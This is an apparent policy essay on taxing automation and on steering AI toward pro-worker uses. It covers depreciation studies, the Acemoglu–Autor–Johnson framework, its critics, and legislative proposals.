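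Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, use confidential census data to follow American factories from 1997 to 2011. They compare the third of plants that gained most from bonus depreciation with the rest. By 2011, the favored plants had increased their capital by 7.8 percent and their employment by 9.5 percent relative to the others. Employment of production workers, the most likely to operate the machines, rose by 11.5 percent. About 90 percent of the increase in production jobs came from plants expanding as their costs fell. Average earnings and productivity did not grow. So-so automation would fit the lack of productivity growth but not the increase in hiring. Curtis and colleagues conclude that the plants did not replace workers with machines.

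Two other studies have more mixed results. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, find that bonus depreciation created local jobs at about $53,000 each but did not raise average earnings. That is a third of the cost per job in the 2020 model and close to what the model predicts for a labor tax cut. But they also find that firms substitute capital for labor more easily over time. Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs*, study US states that adopted the federal tax break. Eligible firms immediately bought more equipment and hired more skilled workers, then cut routine jobs within about two years. The overall effect on employment was insignificant.

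These results make it hard to argue that expensing reduces total employment, and they cast doubt on the model's high cost per job. They are weaker evidence about AI, because factory machines often need operators, whereas software that handles insurance claims may not. The routine jobs in Tuzel and Zhang's study are probably the better comparison. Studies that compare favored firms or places with others also can't show how many of the new jobs were offset by job losses in the others.

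### The 2025 law and the 2026 proposal

Congress has since moved further from the taxes that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. Full expensing was being phased out, and in early 2025 firms could immediately deduct only 40 percent of the cost of equipment. The tax law of July 2025 restored full expensing permanently and extended it to factory buildings. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that this reduced the effective rate on corporate equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent, and the rate on prepackaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. For equipment in unincorporated businesses, the rate went from 8.2 percent to a subsidy of 2.9 percent. The law also made the 2017 cuts in personal income tax permanent, but those were already in force, so workers' income taxes changed little.

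The effect on automation may still be modest. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the new expensing rules lower the overall cost of using business capital by 2.3 percent and will raise investment by about 1.4 percent. Supporters such as the Tax Foundation, a think tank, see the change as a correction that removes a disincentive to invest in machinery, equipment and research. That is right about capital considered alone. The 2020 paper's objection is that taxing machines at a rate near zero is poor policy when labor is taxed at 25 percent or more.

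In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues propose making the marginal taxes on hiring and training workers equal to those on investing in equipment and software, but they give no rates. With the income shares in the 2020 model, a single rate of about 21 percent would raise as much revenue as taxing labor at 25.5 percent and capital at 10 percent, if incomes didn't change. The 2020 paper recommends a larger change, with labor taxed at a lower rate than capital.

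A new deduction for training would do little to equalize the rates, because firms can already deduct training costs immediately. The larger problem is that payroll and income taxes take part of what a trained worker earns. When Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo let people in their model choose how much to invest in their skills, the best labor tax falls to 16.9 percent and the best capital tax rises to 29.21 percent.

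Raising the corporate tax rate would not discourage automation while full expensing remains in place. In the $100 machine example, a higher rate increases the initial saving and the later tax in the same proportion, so the return is still 10 percent. If the company borrows, a higher rate makes the subsidy larger. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) likewise finds that a proportional tax on profits leaves the incentive to automate unchanged. The extra revenue could pay for a cut in payroll taxes, which would make workers cheaper to employ. But to raise the effective tax on machines, Congress would have to limit the deduction it made permanent in 2025.

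## Can governments steer AI toward uses that help workers?

Acemoglu doubts that governments could easily steer AI toward uses that help workers. To encourage AI that creates new tasks, regulators would have to distinguish it from AI that automates low-skill work while empowering managers, and he concedes that they may be unable to. He regards this as a measurement problem, which better methods could in principle solve. He also has political doubts. He calls a redirection of AI "unlikely" and thinks the rules would need international coordination.

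In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson take up the measurement problem by setting out what an official should look for.

### Sorting technologies by their effect on expertise

Acemoglu and colleagues start from expertise, the know-how that a particular task requires. Workers earn high pay for it only if it is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but a guard needs one to three days of training and typically earns about $40,000 a year, while a controller trains for years and earns about $145,000. The 2026 framework sorts technologies into five categories by how they affect the value of expertise.

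| Category | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | A blood oxygen meter that lets a technician do work that once took a lab and a doctor | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
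| New task-creating | Fiber optics, which electricians had to learn to install | Up | Yes |

Better tools get an ambiguous rating because prices can fall faster than output rises, which would leave workers earning less. New tasks have historically been a major source of work. More than six in ten Americans working in 2018 had job specialties that did not exist in 1940. Since 1980, however, much of the new work has appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation has mainly displaced factory and office workers. A government could therefore succeed in promoting new tasks and still do little for displaced workers.

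Acemoglu and colleagues apply the framework to three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras on a technician's hard hat to give step-by-step instructions, so an airline can hire people with no specialized training. Mechanics' pay falls even if airlines hire more of them. The AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant helps people who already know the trade by analyzing photographs and diagnostic data, recommending tests and filling in the paperwork. Mechanics can then handle rarer and harder faults, but beginners also become experts sooner and compete with their seniors. AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft.

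Only Liftoff passes the test outright, because in the example almost nobody services spacecraft yet. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that a later version would expose today's trainees to new competition. This worries them less, but it means the rating depends on when the tool arrives as well as what it does.

### Why firms might buy the wrong tool, and what to do about it

Airlines might not adopt the Assistant without encouragement, even if it makes mechanics more productive. The most persuasive reason is that workers often earn more than they could elsewhere, which gives owners a motive to make them replaceable. Suppose mechanics earn $10 an hour above their next best option, and a tool that removes their bargaining power also lowers output by $4 an hour. The owners still gain $6 an hour. This is the labor market wedge again, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation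 at tasks where workers earn such premiums. That evidence concerns automation in general rather than AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues give other reasons, including that managers in conflict with a union may want to depend less on its members and that workers may not want to learn a new tool. They also repeat his earlier points about AI companies' business models and AI researchers' goals, and say they have little idea how to change those goals.

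Apart from tax and antitrust, their proposals begin with health care and education, where governments already pay much of the cost. Public insurance covers 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that the US spends on health care, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending. Governments could buy tools that support teachers, or have Medicare and Medicaid pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI. The US government has influenced technology this way before. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of US hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10 percent to nearly all of them in less than a decade. But it is harder to get hospitals to use a technology in a particular way than to get them to install it.

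The remaining proposals are less developed:

- Set up a federal AI division to advise agencies that lack the expertise to set such goals.
- Fund research on how people and AI work together, since some combinations perform worse than either alone. The government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024.
- Offer prizes for results, so that public money doesn't settle in advance which idea wins. Acemoglu and colleagues wonder whether US politics could tolerate the many publicly funded failures this would produce.
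- Give workers a formal say in how employers use AI, and limit intrusive monitoring and untested systems that could endanger them.
- Give people more control over AI trained on their work, including systems that employers train on their own staff's performance.
- Loosen licensing rules so that, for example, nurse practitioners with good tools can do more of what doctors do.

Two of these policies would have opposing effects. Control over training data would help experts keep their knowledge scarce, while looser licensing would let others compete with them. Looser licensing would also favor expertise-leveling tools, which count as ambiguous under the framework.

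### Whose expertise should become more valuable?

Gans thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. The technology is supposed to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because few people have it. When schools taught everyone to read, the few who could read before lost their advantage, yet people don't generally describe universal education as bad for workers. He regards expertise-leveling as plainly good because it is what teachers do.

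With the Assistant, an experienced mechanic may lose part of her wage premium while several beginners gain a career. Acemoglu and colleagues accurately call that a mixed result, but an official deciding whether to subsidize the tool needs to know how much each group gains or loses. Gans's comparison with schooling doesn't settle this either, because the beginners' gains could be smaller than the veterans' losses.

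Gans also complains that the policies have no obvious connection to a market failure, which is too harsh on some of them. Worker voice would make it harder for a firm to adopt a wasteful tool just to weaken its employees, and grants could help technologies that path dependence has held back. His criticism is stronger for government expertise and looser licensing, which may be useful but do not correct a bias in the kinds of AI that companies build.

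Automation itself can help many workers. In Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Gans and Avi Goldfarb adapt the two-task model from "Harms of AI" by adding a large group of people who can do only one of the tasks well. AI then automates the other task, which requires a rare skill.

An example with illustrative numbers fits the model's assumptions. One skilled worker does both tasks in two hours and produces a unit of output worth $100. Two other workers lack the skill and each earn $60 in the same time elsewhere. AI can do the skilled task for $20 a unit, but splitting the job lowers productivity by 30 percent. Each of the three can now spend both hours on the remaining task and complete 1.4 units, worth $140, or $112 after paying for the AI. The two workers without the skill nearly double their earnings, and the skilled worker earns $12 more. However, the model holds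 the price of output fixed even though output has more than quadrupled. A lower price could easily turn the skilled worker's gain into a loss.

Both sides of this dispute use ride-hailing as an example. Digital maps automated the knowledge of streets that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring. Agrawal and colleagues count more than ten times as many Uber drivers in 2023 as professional taxi and limousine drivers in the US in 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the earnings of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 percent of the national average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. They accept that millions of newcomers preferred this work to their alternatives, but they don't call the technology pro-worker.

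By the same reasoning, the Automator might be the best of the aircraft tools for a warehouse worker who could never have afforded a mechanic's training, as Acemoglu and colleagues also concede. But the benefit may not last. The Automator's developers eventually want robots to do the physical work, and self-driving taxis, which are spreading across American cities, threaten the drivers who entered the trade through ride-hailing apps. Automating a rare skill creates opportunities only while the rest of the job still needs a person. *Do we want less automation?* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) rejects the idea that automation and augmentation are polar opposites. The ride-hailing case supports that view, but it gives less support to the hope that automation will keep widening opportunity as machines improve.

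### Can anyone plan the effect on jobs?

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, doubts that officials could know enough to steer AI. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) points to inventions whose effects on work surprised people. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets led to careers in financial analysis. A government that designs technology around existing jobs may prevent new kinds of jobs from appearing.

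An official choosing among the aircraft tools would face this uncertainty. If spaceflight stalls, Liftoff will have trained mechanics for jobs that don't exist. If cheaper maintenance leads to many more flights, the Automator might create more jobs than it eliminates. This is a good reason not to license tools individually based on their predicted effect on employment.

This objection is weaker against the proposals for schools and health care, where public agencies already choose which tools to buy and which services to pay for, so they can't really stay neutral. AEI also expects higher wages to follow eventually if AI makes workers more productive, but that can take a long time. British handloom weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the later recovery in wages to new tasks in manufacturing, railways and offices.

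### What clean cars show about redirecting research

Governments can change what engineers invent, at least when they can put a price on the harm. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied car patents across 80 countries. They classed patents on internal combustion engines as dirty and those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean. Hémous, one of the coauthors, explains in *Green Innovation* (2024) that they could calculate a separate fuel price for each carmaker because carmakers sell in many countries where drivers pay different fuel prices. They compared this price with the firm's patents two years later, using data from 1978 to 2005.

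Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Their own past patents and those of others around them also influenced what they invented next. These findings support Acemoglu's claim that incentives can redirect research without an official choosing the invention, and his worry that an early bias sustains itself.

The study is also relevant to his doubt about international coordination. If carmakers respond to the average conditions in the markets they serve, a government's influence depends on the size of its market. The US health system is probably large enough to affect AI development by itself, while a small country would need partners.

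The analogy with AI fails because AI's effects are harder to measure. Burning a liter of gasoline releases a known amount of carbon dioxide whatever the driver's intentions, but an AI tool's effect on labor depends on how an employer uses it. Acemoglu and colleagues show this in their own comparison of two real systems. Empowerment Companion guides custodial workers through their tasks and checks the results with computer vision, to help them become more independent. Amazon uses the Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The researchers guess that the underlying technology is much the same, and they can't tell whether employers would eventually find it more profitable to use Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

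So a subsidy for Companion might pay for surveillance. Better ways of classifying software would not prevent this, because the outcome depends on how the employer uses the software after buying it. Officials would have to monitor workplaces instead, tracking pay, staffing and the decisions workers still make themselves. Payrolls and investment are much easier to observe, which makes equalizing the taxes on labor and capital the closest equivalent to a carbon price. It would change firms' incentives without requiring anyone to decide whether a program is pro-worker.

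### What if AI is simply very good?

The economic case for discouraging automation assumes that the last tasks firms automate save them little. In footnote 9 of the 2020 tax paper, Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that this case can fail if technology, rather than cost, limits automation. Firms would then like to automate more tasks but have no machine that can do them. Once such a machine exists, it may be far cheaper than the worker from the start, and blocking it would sacrifice a large gain.

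AI often fits the footnote better than the main model. For years, no software could draft a useful repair report from a factory's sensor data and help tickets. An AI tool from the electrical company Schneider Electric now can, and it has reportedly halved the average time engineers spend on maintenance reports. That is more than a so-so improvement in the task, although writing reports is only part of an engineer's job.

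Acemoglu assumed much less in his best-known forecast. In 2024, he predicted that AI would raise US productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI would profitably affect, about 5 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. Doubling both numbers would quadruple the gain to nearly 3 percent. His inputs came from studies of early systems, so the forecast now mostly reflects what those systems could do.

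In February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson still argued that AI would be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement. They reasoned that an automated system has to be right almost all the time, whereas an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes because an expert checks its work. Models have become considerably more capable since then, especially in software and mathematics, and each gain in reliability weakens this argument. Their paper's evidence on jobs is mixed. US employment of translators has declined only modestly, even though translation tools have become proficient and widespread. At a Chinese delivery platform, an AI voice tool let workers with hearing impairments call customers, and their performance rose above that of other workers.

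Large productivity gains would weaken the claim that automation wastes resources, but not the concern about who benefits. Governments would then have less reason to prevent the automation and more reason to share the gains. Creating new tasks would still be worthwhile, but only where people keep an advantage over machines. Even Liftoff would not help workers if robots could service spacecraft as well as mechanics can.

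### What governments have proposed and adopted

When politicians discuss AI and work, they mostly propose more AI rather than a different kind. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Enabling adoption and investment made up 55.2 percent of the responses speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation 2.3 percent. Even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred dealt with AI and work.

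The pattern suggests a difficult start for Acemoglu's program, though it comes from speeches rather than laws, and the investment category would include spending on pro-worker tools. Parties in government favored enablement more than opposition parties did. Although workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, those parties took the same side as the mainstream right. International competition adds to the difficulty. A government that discourages labor-replacing AI will worry about losing business to countries like Singapore, which has put AI adoption at the center of its economic strategy.

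Some laws already restrict particular uses of AI. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Governments can also steer AI through the tools they give their own employees. The US patent office began adding AI to its search software in 2021, and almost 80 percent of its examiners had used an AI search feature by June 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call this use of AI pro-worker, if examiners spend the time they save comparing inventions in more depth.

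In the US Congress, Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (September 2026) would tax large technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund." According to the bill's supporters, it would finance job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. Most of this would help workers adapt to AI, whatever direction it takes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers, which would slow AI in general, including the uses that help workers.

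State proposals come closer to influencing how employers use AI. A New Jersey bill would give workers a voice in how AI affects their jobs and stop employers from using AI on workers' devices to monitor them off duty, according to the campaign site FAIR Act NJ (2026). Around Labor Day, California unions were pressing Governor Gavin Newsom to sign protections against AI in the workplace, CBS News reported in *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026).

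Two think tanks want to go further. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls for giving workers more power to counter employers as they deploy AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026) proposes industry-wide bargaining and boards that set standards for each industry.

Bargaining has an advantage over subsidies and product rules because workers can see how an employer uses a tool after buying it. A union could accept something like Empowerment Companion and object if managers began using it for surveillance. But unions represent people who already have the jobs. Certified mechanics would have good reason to oppose the Automator and might resist the Assistant too, while the beginners who could gain from either would not be represented in the negotiations.
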